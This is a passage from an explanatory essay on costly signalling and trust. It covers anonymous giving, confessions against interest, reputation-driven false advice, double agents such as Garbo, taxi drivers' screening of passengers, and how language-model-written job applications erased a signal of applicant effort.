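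That result was probably the first of the three. The project selected experiments that compared treatments, and the treatment in Jordan's experiments was whether others could see how a participant decided. The supplement to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* lists the retests of whether one factor changes the effect of another, and Jordan's is not among them. This is consistent with a simple comparison between observed and unobserved participants, but also with a comparison of how much observers trusted the two kinds of cooperator. At least two of the three claims therefore still rest on the original experiments alone, including at least one of the claims that uncalculating cooperators are more trusted and that they are more trustworthy.

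If the first claim is the one that failed, the finding may help observers. People who don't calculate less when someone is watching are not being spontaneous for show. Not calculating would be a sign rather than a signal, and opportunists would be less likely to fake it. But this helps only if uncalculating cooperators are more trustworthy, and nobody seems to have repeated that test.

A quick decision is not always a more reliable signal than a considered one. In three newer studies by the Czech research laboratory LEVYNA, more than 2,200 participants in total chose costly signals either under time pressure or with time to think. Under time pressure, high-cost signals distinguished cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly, but did not consistently predict who would cooperate later. With time to think, cooperative people tended to choose low-cost signals, which better predicted later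 cooperation.

### Hiding a good deed

An audience can make a good deed less convincing, which gives donors a reason to hide their gifts, but few do. Bénabou and Tirole report that anonymous donations typically make up less than 1% of the total, although people widely consider them the most admirable. A gift nobody hears about can't improve the donor's reputation. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak, in *The signal-burying game can explain why we obscure positive traits*, point out that anonymity is seldom complete. The charity, close friends or other donors often learn who gave, and that the donor did not want public credit.

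In their model, a sender can display a costly signal or bury it. Observers discover a buried signal only some of the time, but when they do, they know the sender buried it. Suppose the signal is a gift to charity and there are three types of sender: outstanding, decent and poor. The poor type can't afford to give. Half of all observers are demanding and want only outstanding partners, while the other half are easygoing and also accept decent ones.

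In the numbers they use for their simulations, a buried gift comes to light a third of the time. An outstanding donor gains 12 from a demanding partner and 3 from an easygoing one, and a decent donor gains 4 from either. If demanding observers accept only donors who buried their gifts, the average gains are:

| | Displays the gift | Buries the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding donor | 1.5 | 2.5 |
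| Decent donor | 2 | 1.3 |

For example, an outstanding donor who displays his gift wins over only the easygoing half of observers, for an average gain of 3/2. If he hides it, he has a one-in-three chance of winning over whomever he meets. Winning someone over is worth (12 + 3)/2 on average, so his expected gain is 5/2. The gift costs 1 either way. Outstanding donors therefore hide their gifts and decent ones display them, so the demanding observers are right to treat hidden and displayed gifts differently.

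Hiding a gift again works as a signal because outstanding donors lose less by it than others do. A donor who hides a gift loses the admiration of easygoing people who never hear of it, and an outstanding donor has less use for their admiration. In other versions of the game, he loses less because his good deeds are more likely to come to light anyway. Boasting has the opposite effect. An academic who keeps mentioning her awards may give the impression that she wanted them for the attention, which makes her less attractive as a colleague or editor.

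Burying a signal differs from leaving it out. Hoffman and colleagues mention data from the economists Harbaugh and To suggesting that academics at more prestigious universities tend not to give their titles in voicemail greetings. These academics leave out a signal, but they can expect callers to learn of their standing in other ways. An anonymous donor who buries a signal has already paid for it and may get nothing in return.

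Donors have reason to feign modesty when the risk of remaining unknown is too small. In the example, a decent donor would start hiding his gifts if more than half of all hidden gifts were discovered, because he would then gain more than 2 by hiding them. Demanding observers could no longer tell him from an outstanding donor. The same would happen if he valued a demanding partner at more than 8.

When senders in the model can choose how deeply to bury a signal, outstanding senders bury it only deeply enough to keep decent ones from copying them. Bénabou and Tirole also note that people may keep quiet about a good deed hoping others will hear of it another way. A donor who asks a friend to let his secret slip has removed most of the risk that no one would find out, and that risk made his silence informative. The observer should therefore consider how she heard about the gift.

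Hoffman and colleagues support their argument with computer simulations in which senders and observers imitate more successful players. Outstanding senders learned to hide their signals under the conditions the theory predicts. The simulations show that this custom could arise and last, but they don't test whether real anonymous donors are more trustworthy than those whose names are on buildings. Some donors stay anonymous simply because they don't want other charities to ask them for money.

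### Punishing when nobody is watching

Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that concern for reputation affects people's conduct even when there is nobody to impress. The earlier study of punishment found that when others are watching, a person who wants to look trustworthy has less reason to punish a cheat if he can share money with someone instead. In a one-time anonymous encounter, neither act can improve his reputation, so the chance to share should give him no reputational reason to punish less.

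In four anonymous experiments with 6,076 participants in total, people were more likely to pay to punish selfishness when they had no chance to share. In seven others, with 8,440 participants, people also reported more outrage when they could not share.

Jordan and Rand attribute this to a rule of thumb. Many people act as though others were watching, because their reputation is usually at stake and checking for exceptions takes effort and may look calculating. Their example is an employee who misses a collection for the homeless at work and later sees a stranger insult a homeless man in the street. Although no colleague is there to see, the employee may feel angrier, and be more likely to speak up, than if he had had the chance to give.

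If people are following a rule of thumb, those who think less carefully should follow it more. In the anonymous experiments, the opportunity to share did affect punishment more among people who think less carefully. This difference did not appear in experiments where observers could see the punishment, as one would expect if careful people ignore their reputation only when they notice that it isn't at stake. It also did not appear for outrage, which costs nothing to report.

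Another explanation is that people who had declined to share felt hypocritical about punishing someone else for selfishness. Hypocrisy would affect only those who declined, whereas the signalling explanation applies to everyone who had the chance to share. Jordan and Rand found some evidence that hypocrisy and sympathy with the selfish did not fully explain the effect.

People can also signal to themselves. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people forget why they acted more easily than what they did, so they may do good deeds in private to think well of themselves later. In the model, this motive works exactly like the wish to impress others, and a reward undermines it in the same way.

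An observer who happens to learn of a private good deed can rule out a deliberate performance for her benefit, but not every image motive. If the sender acted from habit, he may well do the same again in ordinary circumstances. The habit is less reassuring when he would gain so much from betrayal that he would stop to check whether anyone was watching.

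## Actions that damage the sender's own reputation

Donors who hide their gifts give up praise. Other senders go further and do things that make people think worse of them. An employee may admit a mistake that nobody had noticed, or a politician may praise a rival. Such acts can be convincing because someone who cared only about their reputation would seem to have no reason to do them.

When observers treat an act as evidence of honesty because it damages the sender's reputation, they remove the damage. If they conclude that a politician who praises a rival is honest, the praise improves his reputation, and an opportunist has as much reason to offer it as anyone else.

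### Who punishes and who rewards

The puzzle disappears if different people punish and reward the act. A politician who praises a rival's policy may win the trust of undecided voters but anger activists in his own party. Suppose the voters' trust is worth 10 to any politician. If the harm from the activists' anger is 4, every politician will praise rivals. If the harm is 12, a politician who cares only about his career will stay silent. One who also wants the policy to succeed, and values his praise's contribution to that at 5, still gains 3 by speaking. When the harm is between 10 and 15, only politicians who care about something besides their standing will offer the praise.

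However, an action that seems to damage the sender's reputation is a costly signal only if it does damage it with some audience. In *Politicians and trustworthiness* (2010), participants trusted a candidate more if he acted against his apparent interest, for example by praising an opponent, than if he attacked the opponent or praised himself. They were also more willing to consider voting for him, whatever his party. The candidate lost nothing with this audience and may have won votes. An opportunist would do the same unless another audience, such as his own party, punished him for it.

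The reason an audience disapproves also matters. Bursztyn, Egorov and Jensen (2018), in *Cool to be Smart or Smart to be Cool?*, offered American high school students a course to prepare for a college entrance exam. Fewer students signed up when their classmates could find out, and the drop was almost the same in two very different school settings. In one setting students wanted to hide their effort, and in the other their low ability. An observer who knew only that a student had signed up despite his classmates' disapproval would not know whether he had risked being seen as hardworking or as less able.

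### Statements against interest

American judges generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside court that someone else repeats to prove that it is true, because the speaker was not under oath and the other side cannot question him. *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to his money, property or freedom that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. The rule's drafters assumed, in a note quoted by New Jersey Courts, that people don't make damaging statements about themselves unless they have good reason to think them true.

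The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) shows how narrow this reasoning is. Police found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a rental car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted to a federal agent that he was transporting the drugs and said they belonged to Fredel Williamson. He later refused to testify at Williamson's trial, so the agent told the court what Harris had said, and the jury convicted Williamson.

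The Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment upholding the conviction. It held that the exception covers only the particular remarks that damage the speaker, not the other remarks in the same confession. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that mixing falsehood with damaging truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Harris had first told a story about a Cuban supplier and a delivery to a dumpster, then admitted he had made up much of it. His remarks about Williamson did him little harm and might have helped him, because minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences than its leaders, especially if they help the authorities catch those leaders.

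Four of the nine justices would have gone further and excluded everything Harris said. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for them that the police had caught him with the drugs, so he had little chance of successfully denying that he knew about them. A confession harms the speaker only to the extent that it leaves him worse off than silence would have, so a man caught with 19 kilograms of cocaine loses much less by confessing than a man nobody suspects.

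In an opinion published by Justia, an appeals court accepts that people who incriminate themselves are much more likely to be guilty than people who protest their innocence, but warns that a confession may also be an attempt to get leniency, settle a grudge or protect a friend.

For this reason, the federal rule requires other circumstances to clearly support a confession in a criminal case. According to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*, judges must now also weigh any evidence that supports or undermines it. If someone other than the defendant confesses to a murder, for example, it matters whether a witness saw that person near the scene. Some federal courts had previously considered only the statement and how the speaker came to make it. Colorado's courts had a similar restriction, and a committee of the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) was considering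 whether to drop it.

The exception doesn't require the speaker to be a good person. O'Connor's argument applies even to people who "are not especially honest", since they also want to avoid prison. The argument concerns only what the speaker believes, so a sincere but mistaken statement can still qualify.

### Confessing before anyone asks

Suppose an employee has taken money from his employer. He will lose 20 if his employer finds out for herself and 12 if he confesses first. An employee who cares only about these losses will confess if he thinks the chance of discovery is above 60%. Another employee would also feel guilty if he stayed silent, which for him is equivalent to losing another 6. He will confess if he thinks the chance is above 30%.

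A confession is therefore evidence of conscience if the chance of discovery seemed to be between 30% and 60%. Below that range neither employee would confess, and above it both would, so the employer should give little credit to a confession made the day before an audit.

By confessing, he also tells her about the theft. If she had no suspicions, she may reasonably trust him less than she did before, although more than if she had discovered the theft herself. The confession may also be a performance, as when a double agent admits minor offences to win the trust of people he means to betray.

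### Breaking with one's own side

A party member who criticises his party in public risks being judged disloyal. The economist Glenn Loury argued in 1994 that groups judge people's loyalty by what they say. The most loyal members usually also care most about staying in good standing, so they avoid remarks that would get them expelled. Someone who makes such a remark is therefore more likely than average to be disloyal. Members who share the group's values but disagree with one of its policies know this and keep quiet, so an even larger share of the open critics are disloyal.

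Outsiders may judge the critic more favourably for the same remark, because they can infer that he believed it strongly enough to risk losing his friends. Both conclusions can be right, because the insiders are judging whether he will support the group and the outsiders whether he says what he thinks.

Outsiders have reason to think a member who criticises his own group is sincere only if he has something to lose. A member who had already decided to leave loses little by criticising the group, and one who expects a job and a warm welcome from its opponents may even gain. A critic who stays and continues to depend on the people he has offended provides better evidence of sincerity.

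### Hostages and burned bridges

Sometimes a sender gives the observer the means to damage him later. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a kidnapper who wants to release his victim but fears the victim will identify him. The victim can confess to something shameful or, if he has nothing to confess, do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then ruin him if he talks. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), Diego Gambetta argues that criminals use compromising information about each other in this way because they can't sue a partner for cheating them.

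A secret handed over as a *hostage* is a tied-hands cost, like the fine in the one-round trust example. If releasing the secret would harm an opportunist more than betraying the observer would benefit him, she can rely on him without learning whether he is honest.

A sender who gives the receiver a damaging secret as a hostage can't cancel the penalty, as he could with a fine he set for himself. But he has to trust her not to release the secret out of spite or demand money to keep it quiet. If he expects her to do either, he will refuse to hand it over, even if he is honest. The two can reduce this risk by exchanging secrets of similar value. The method also fails if the secret is false or already widely known, or if the sender's reputation is already ruined.

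Burning bridges damages the sender at once. Suppose a man who has changed sides earns 10 by serving his new allies loyally. Betraying them would earn him 5, plus 8 from being welcomed back by his old friends, for a total of 13, so his new allies have reason to worry. If he publicly insults his old friends and they will never take him back, betrayal would earn him only 5. His new allies can then rely on him because he has no other group to join. They would be wrong to count on the same loyalty if a third group offered him a place.

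### The adviser who fears sounding biased

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) uses a mathematical model to show that fear of damage to reputation can also lead an honest sender to lie. In one illustration, an investor doesn't know whether her financial adviser is honest or biased. An honest adviser wants exactly what she wants, while a biased adviser has surplus stock to sell and always wants her to buy more.

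Suppose an asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's private information about it is right three times out of four. He either recommends the asset or warns against it, and the investor decides how much to buy. She sees how the asset performs and later consults the same adviser about a second asset.

At the second meeting the adviser has no reputation left to protect, so an honest adviser tells his client what he thinks and a biased one recommends the asset whatever he thinks. The more she trusts him by then, the more weight she gives his recommendation. An honest adviser therefore wants to build a good reputation at the first meeting, even if he doesn't care what people think of him, because it will make his later advice more useful to her.

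Now suppose she thinks at first that he is as likely to be honest as biased, and that honest advisers tell the truth while biased ones always recommend. After the first asset, she should put the chance that he is honest at:

| | Asset does well | Asset does badly |
|---|---|---|
| He recommended it | 43% | 20% |
| He warned against it | 100% | 100% |

An adviser's reputation, meaning the probability that he is honest, falls from 50% to 43% when he recommends an asset, even if the asset does well. Honest advisers recommend 75 of every 100 assets that do well, but biased advisers recommend all 100, so an adviser who recommended one has a 75/175 chance of being honest. A warning raises his reputation even if it proves wrong, because with these numbers only honest advisers give warnings.

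An honest adviser who has good news about the first asset can therefore gain the investor's complete trust at the second meeting by falsely warning against it, but she makes a worse decision now. If he recommends the asset, she makes a better decision now but trusts him less later. Morris's formulas imply that with these figures he will tell the truth unless the second decision is about 12 times as important as the first.

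If the second decision is more important than that, honest advisers start to give false warnings. A larger share of recommendations then comes from biased advisers, so a recommendation does even more damage to an adviser's reputation. The investor also learns to pay less attention to warnings, so a false one harms her less and honest advisers have less reason to avoid it. Biased advisers issue warnings too, because a recommendation now hurts their reputation more and persuades her less. If the second decision is important enough, the first round of advice contains no information, even though honest advisers and the investor want the same thing.

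The opposite happens in Spence's model, where a stronger wish to stand out would lead able applicants to buy more education, which would still cost the less able twice as much. In Morris's model, the cost of a false warning is the harm it does to the investor, and that cost disappears when she stops listening.

The investor can also gain from the adviser's concern for his reputation. A biased adviser may occasionally tell the truth to look honest, and the investor may learn which kind of adviser she has. These gains can be larger or smaller than the loss from false warnings. When the first decision matters enough, honest advisers tell the truth, and she gets these gains without the loss. Morris points out that the worst outcome is certain only when the first decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the harm.

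The argument applies to many kinds of advice. During the Cold War, a foreign policy analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba risked sounding soft on communism, and could protect his influence on other questions by recommending against them. But the argument depends on the listener knowing which direction the bias would take. If the investor had been equally worried about an adviser who wanted her to buy too little, she would have been as suspicious of a warning as of a recommendation to buy. In that case, honest advisers in Morris's two-message model could tell the truth.

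### The honest mechanic

A damaged reputation can be even more destructive if observers can walk away. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which an honest expert's wish to look good eliminates everything he and his customers could have gained from each other. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) explains the example and extends it to other markets.

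A car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic has the same interests as his customers, while a bad one replaces every engine. Each customer comes only once and knows which repairs the mechanic has done for earlier customers, but not whether their cars needed them.

Suppose the right repair is worth 10 to a customer and the wrong one costs her 30. A bad mechanic does the right repair half the time, so she loses 10 on average by going to him. If honest mechanics always do the right repair, she gains 10 by going to one. She should therefore go to a mechanic when the chance that he is bad is below one half.

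Suppose the chance that a mechanic is bad starts at 10%. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. Over four replacements in a row, the chance rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%, after which no customers will come.

Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced three engines in a row, and the fourth car also needs a new one. If he replaces it, he loses all his future customers. If he does a tune-up instead, he harms this customer but proves he is not a bad mechanic, since bad mechanics never do tune-ups. A mechanic who cares enough about future business will do the tune-up.

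The fourth customer can foresee this. Whatever her car needed, an honest mechanic would give her a tune-up and a bad one would give her a new engine, so she would lose 10 on average with either and stays away. Three replacements in a row are now enough to end the mechanic's business, so an honest mechanic has the same reason to refuse the third customer an engine when she needs one. She stays away too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. An honest mechanic who is patient enough ends up with almost nothing, whereas one who thought only about the current repair would do the right one every time.

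Ely and colleagues identify two main conditions for this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and any behavior by the mechanic that makes them want to come must sometimes look like a bad mechanic's. Staying away also prevents customers from learning that they were wrong about him. The market can survive if customers think it likely enough that he is committed to honest repairs whatever the consequences. Ely and Välimäki show that it can also survive if customers have long-run interests.

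Forgetting doesn't easily solve the problem. In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, customers remember only the most recent repairs. If their memory is short, they keep coming but never learn enough to change their decisions. If it is longer, a run of engine replacements drives them away, and later customers stay away because earlier ones did.

Real customers react to unwelcome findings. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that drivers subject to California's compulsory vehicle emission inspections were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives an inspector a reason to pass cars that should fail. The parallel with the model is only partial, because a driver may want a pass even if his car is polluting, whereas customers in the model want the right repair.

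### When accepting the damage is credible

An honest mechanic who replaced the fourth engine would be sacrificing his business to help his customer, but she couldn't tell, because a bad mechanic would have replaced it too. Damage to a sender's reputation is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest sender would have gained less, or lost more, from the same act.

The easiest remedy is often to let someone else check. If another mechanic could inspect the old engine, the honest mechanic could replace it without damaging his reputation. If Morris's adviser could prove later what he had known, he could safely recommend a good asset. Morris also considers an adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake. Such an adviser still has a reason to avoid false warnings when the investor stops listening, so he is more likely to distinguish himself from a biased adviser.

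An observer without these safeguards can still consider which way a dishonest sender would lean. If an adviser has stock to sell, a warning against buying it is more convincing than a recommendation. But the observer should not reward warnings so heavily that honest advisers start to invent them.

The receiver should also ask whether the sender still needs the reputation he is risking. An adviser about to retire has little to lose by saying unpopular things. He may be more candid as a result, since an honest adviser with no reputation to protect has no reason to give false warnings. But his willingness to offend people is weak evidence of courage, and a biased adviser in the same position has no reason to hold back.

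### Why the secure can stay silent

Some people risk a bad impression by not sending a signal that others send. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school?*, call this *countersignalling*. For example, someone with an excellent reputation may ignore an accusation that an ordinary person would rush to refute.

In their main example, which concerns ability, weak, average and excellent job applicants are worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer, who pays each one what she expects him to be worth. Weak applicants had poor grades at school, and the others had good ones. Each applicant can mention good grades in his interview, and the employer will also get a reference from his former boss. Excellent applicants expect a good reference, weak ones expect a bad one, and average ones have an even chance of either.

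Suppose the employer believes that only average applicants mention their grades. An average applicant receives 700 if he mentions his. If he keeps quiet, a good reference will make him look excellent and a bad one will make him look weak, so he can expect (900 + 400)/2 = 650. He therefore does better by mentioning his grades. An excellent applicant would receive 700 by mentioning his grades and 900 by keeping quiet, so he keeps quiet. A weak applicant would gain 300 by lying about his grades, so he also keeps quiet if getting caught would cost him at least that much on average. Only average applicants then mention their grades, as the employer believed.

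Mentioning his grades would cost the excellent applicant nothing, but his silence works as a signal because it would be too risky for an average applicant. The references don't have to be perfectly accurate. If a quarter of excellent applicants got bad references and a quarter of weak ones got good references, and the two groups were equally common, excellent applicants could expect 712.5 by keeping quiet, still slightly more than 700.

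Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment with two games. At first, players behaved almost identically in both games. Many high-quality senders then learned to leave out the signal in the game where observers had extra information about senders, but almost none did in the other game.

Employers need the references to tell excellent applicants from weak ones, because both behave alike in the interview. Similarly, innocent and guilty people may both ignore an accusation, so an observer who knows nothing else about them should not take silence as a sign of confidence. *False Modesty* adds that people are more likely to keep good news to themselves when the standard for it is easy to meet or others already think well of them. If the standard is hard enough, everyone who meets it says so.

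### The sincere fanatic

Imagine a man who publicly admits that he burned down a laboratory, although nobody suspected him. He expects to go to prison, and most people will despise him. He did it for a political movement, hopes that others will follow his example, and says that he would do it again.

An observer might draw three conclusions from an admission like this: that the statement is true, that the man cares about more than his reputation, and that his aims are good. The first is fairly safe, at least about the fire, because few people would invite a prison sentence for something they hadn't done. But his willingness to suffer shows only that he believes what he says, so it isn't evidence that his political theories are correct. The second is less certain than it looks, since his comrades may admire him for the admission, and theirs may be the only opinion he values. The third doesn't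 follow from the other two, because a person can be truthful and devoted to something beyond himself while intending serious harm.

The mistake can be large. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, some would accept public disgrace for a cause:

| | Number in the group | Would accept disgrace | Number who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| Honest people | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Fanatics | 10 | 90% | 9 |

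Of the 18 people who accept disgrace, 15 care about more than their reputation, so the probability that such a person is sincere is 83%, up from 40% in the whole group. But only 6 of the 18 are honest, so the probability that the person's aims are good rises only from 30% to 33%. The probability that the person is a fanatic rises from 10% to 50%.

If an observer gains 10 by trusting an honest person, loses 10 by trusting an opportunist and loses 40 by trusting a fanatic, she loses 7 on average by trusting a random member of the group. She loses about 18 on average by trusting someone who has accepted disgrace. Although accepting disgrace is good evidence of sincerity, here it should make her more cautious.

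To tell an honest person from a fanatic, an observer needs to see an act that would require the fanatic to give up something he values. A fanatic may readily sacrifice his freedom and good name, but he will find it much harder to admit that his movement has wronged someone, or to help its victims at the movement's expense.

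## How an untrustworthy sender can imitate costly signals

A fanatic who accepts disgrace is at least sincere, but an opportunist may also accept a heavy loss if he expects to profit from it. A signal deters opportunists only while they would lose more by sending it than they would gain from being trusted. Both amounts can change, and an opportunist may find a way to send the signal without taking the loss.

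### A prize worth waiting for

Suppose an opportunist behaves honestly for 20 rounds, passing up small thefts worth 1 a round. The observer then trusts him with 50, which he steals, for a net gain of 30. If she never trusted him with more than 15, the same plan would lose him 5, so he would not bother with it. Twenty rounds of good conduct are therefore good evidence of honesty if the most he could ever steal is 15, but much weaker evidence if he can expect to steal 50.

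The plan is less attractive if the relationship might end early. With a 5% chance of that after each round, he has only a 36% chance of reaching the prize, and his expected profit falls from 30 to about 5. With a 10% chance, he would expect to lose nearly 3.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a patient opportunist. An informed sender repeatedly advises an observer who doesn't know whether he is a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. After each decision, she finds out whether his advice was true. Giving true advice is a sacrifice for an enemy because it helps the person he wants to harm. But a single lie reveals that he is an enemy, and she will never believe him again. He therefore tells the truth while the stakes are low and deceives her when a decision is important enough to justify losing her trust.

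The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes a waiter named Vincent who did something similar over one dinner. When the first customer in a large party chose a starter, Vincent would say that it wasn't at its best that evening and suggest a cheaper one. He had apparently acted against his own interest, so the table was more inclined to listen when he recommended the most expensive wine.

An opportunist can also build trust by doing nothing. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy with a secret source of information who leaves it unused for a while. His target starts to act more openly after concluding that the spy knows nothing.

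An observer can learn less from a long record than its length suggests, because some opportunists are patient. Suppose that of 100 senders, 50 are honest, 40 will steal at the first opportunity and 10 will wait for the prize of 50. After one round, 60 senders still have a clean record, and the chance that a given one of them is honest is 83%. The chance is the same after 20 rounds, because the 10 patient senders are still waiting.

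Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested how well people cope with this problem. Each observer played 20 rounds with the same sender. In each round, the sender knew a fact and sent the observer a message about it, and the observer then guessed the fact. The fifth round counted five times as much as each of the others. One sender in five was a computer program that always told the truth. The rest were people, who earned more the further the observer's guess was from the truth. Observers knew how many senders were programs and that the human senders lied about half the time. After each round, they learned whether the message had been true.

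If all the human senders waited until the fifth round to lie, observers would believe the first four messages and ignore the fifth, so waiting would not benefit the senders. In equilibrium, only 14% of them should wait. The published version, *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, reports that 28% did. Those who waited earned an average of 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner.

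The tactic worked because observers trusted a clean record too much. Of every 100 senders, about 22 were people waiting to lie in the fifth round and 20 were programs. After four true messages, the fifth was therefore about as likely to be false as true, but observers acted as if the chance of a lie was about 29%. Among observers who had seen four true messages, 57% never became more cautious, even in the fifth round. Only 24% grew steadily more trusting and then became cautious in the fifth round.

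Ettinger and Jehiel think that most observers treated human senders as if they lied at random. Someone who lies half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of telling the truth four times in a row. On that assumption, four true messages raise the chance that the sender is a program from 20% to 80%. The observers' mistake was to base the likelihood ratio on the average liar instead of on liars who had a reason to wait before lying.

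In another version, the game ended after the fifth round, and Ettinger and Jehiel found that only 5% of human senders used the tactic. In theory, the later rounds should have made no difference. They tentatively suggest that senders didn't expect observers to be so naive in a final round.

An observer can gain from good conduct even when it is a pretence. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) describes a relationship in which one party supplies information to another, possibly biased, party that uses it to make decisions. For example, a manufacturer might tell a retailer what it knows about demand. A biased retailer may at first make the decisions the manufacturer wants, so that the manufacturer keeps sharing information. This works when the stakes start small and grow, because the retailer then always has more to gain later. The greater the possible conflict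 between them, the smaller the stakes should be at first and the faster they should grow. The manufacturer does not want to expose a biased retailer at the start, because it benefits from the retailer's decisions while the pretence lasts. But a biased retailer is sure to make the last and largest decision in its own favour.

### Who really pays

In the earlier three-round example, a signal costing 20 deterred a thief who would gain 15 from being trusted. If an accomplice refunded 6 of the 20, the thief would profit by 1. The observer would see a payment of 20 with or without the refund.

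British intelligence used true information as a costly signal during the Second World War. The security service, MI5, took control of German spies in Britain and used them to mislead Germany. The Germans would soon have stopped believing agents who sent only falsehoods, so the British also gave them true information to send. Some of it was trivial, and some was important but timed to arrive too late to be useful.

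The most successful of these agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He invented a network of informants, and the Germans paid its expenses. In November 1942, he wrote to warn them of the Allied landings in North Africa. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but MI5 made sure it arrived after them. His German controllers regretted the delay and praised the report.

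In the early hours of 6 June 1944, Garbo tried to warn the Germans by radio of the invasion of Normandy. The British had timed the message to be too late for the German army to do much about it. The German radio operators in Madrid did not answer for several hours, which delayed the warning further, and Garbo complained bitterly about their negligence. Three days later, he reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces around Calais for weeks, although his message was only one part of a much larger deception. That summer the Germans awarded him the Iron Cross.

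A genuine spy would have risked his life to warn the Germans about the Normandy landings. The double agent Garbo ran no such risk when he sent the warning, because the British authorities were helping him, and they gave up only a secret that the Germans were about to discover on the beaches. The Germans saw the risk a genuine spy would have taken but didn't see how little Garbo and the British had given up.

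The spy's handlers might have learned more from the timing of his warnings. Suppose a genuine spy gets half of his important warnings through in time, and a double agent never does. Each late warning then halves the odds that the spy is genuine, however accurate the warning is. If the odds started at 4 to 1, two late warnings would make them even.

Germany used the same method against the Soviet Union. According to Ettinger and Jehiel, German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, the most important Soviet spy network in western Europe. It kept using them to send Moscow accurate and important information, probably to mislead Moscow at a key moment. Genuine spies had already built the network's reputation, so the Germans did not have to. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's leader, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate after his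 arrest and got a warning to Moscow.

Trust can also make an agent more dangerous. *Trusting a Double Agent* (Grant, 2021) models an agent who deals with two rival intelligence services. The more one service trusts him, the more inclined he is to side against it, because he can gain an advantage only at the expense of a service that trusts him.

If a lie is punished only after it is discovered, the sender may be able to shift the blame to someone else. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili, 2025) gives the example of reposting on social media. People who make a false claim in their own words risk their reputations, but those who repost it can persuade just as many readers and later deny that they endorsed it. When an interviewer challenged Donald Trump for retweeting made-up crime statistics, he replied that it was only a retweet and "wasn't from me".

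### Copying only what the observer sees

Suppose an honest used-car dealer spends 8 on inspecting a car and 1 on a certificate of inspection, and buyers see only the certificate. If trust is worth 15 to a dishonest dealer, he will skip the inspection and print the certificate for 1. Although the honest dealer spent 9, his certificate is no evidence of honesty, because buyers can't see the inspection, which is the part that would have been expensive to imitate.

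Taxi drivers face a similar problem when they decide whom to pick up. They want to know what a passenger intends, but a robber only has to look and act harmless. In *Streetwise*, Gambetta and Hamill (2005) studied drivers in New York and Belfast, where a mistake could be fatal. An American taxi driver was 60 times as likely as the average worker to be murdered on the job, and at least 250 New York livery cab drivers were murdered between 1990 and May 2002.

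The drivers preferred passengers they knew over strangers, and people who phoned for a taxi over people who hailed one in the street. They also preferred passengers who looked well off, and those who seemed absorbed in their own affairs over those who asked a lot of questions. In Belfast, where Catholics and Protestants lived largely in separate areas after decades of violence, many drivers preferred passengers of their own religion.

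Some of these signs are easier to copy than others. A robber can easily put on a good coat and a friendly manner. Phoning for a taxi is riskier for him because he may leave a number or an address that the police can trace, which an honest passenger has no reason to mind. He may also find it hard to look absorbed in his own affairs while he watches the driver and waits for a quiet street. But he could use a stolen phone or practise looking bored, so neither sign proves that a passenger is honest.

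A screening rule can keep excluding honest people after robbers have learned to get round it. Suppose 60% of honest passengers and 20% of robbers are well dressed. A driver who accepts only well-dressed passengers avoids 80% of robbers and turns away 40% of his honest customers. If every robber then starts dressing well, the driver avoids none of them but still turns away 40% of his honest customers.

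It is hard to know how well the taxi drivers judged people. Gambetta and Hamill point out that the signs may or may not be reliable indicators of intent. A driver who refuses someone never finds out whether that person would have robbed him, so he can go on believing in a useless sign for years.

### When writing became cheap

Employers could once treat a tailored job application as evidence that the applicant had read the advertisement and made an effort. Large language models can now write one in seconds. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score applications from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely the writer had engaged with the particular job.

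Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, raising the score by one standard deviation, about 3 points, improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less, a large amount for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care about the score, because applicants who spent longer on an application usually scored higher and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the application, but the signal was informative because many people made even less effort.

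In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that wrote applications automatically. Those applications later scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for applications from before ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024, one standard deviation in the score was worth only $15 to an applicant, and the score no longer predicted who would do the job well. Among applications written with the tool, the ones that took longer scored lower.

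The applications' scores varied more than before, and employers could still tell a tailored application from a generic one, but the difference was no longer evidence of effort. Employers also couldn't see who had used the tool, so people who still wrote their own applications got less credit for them.

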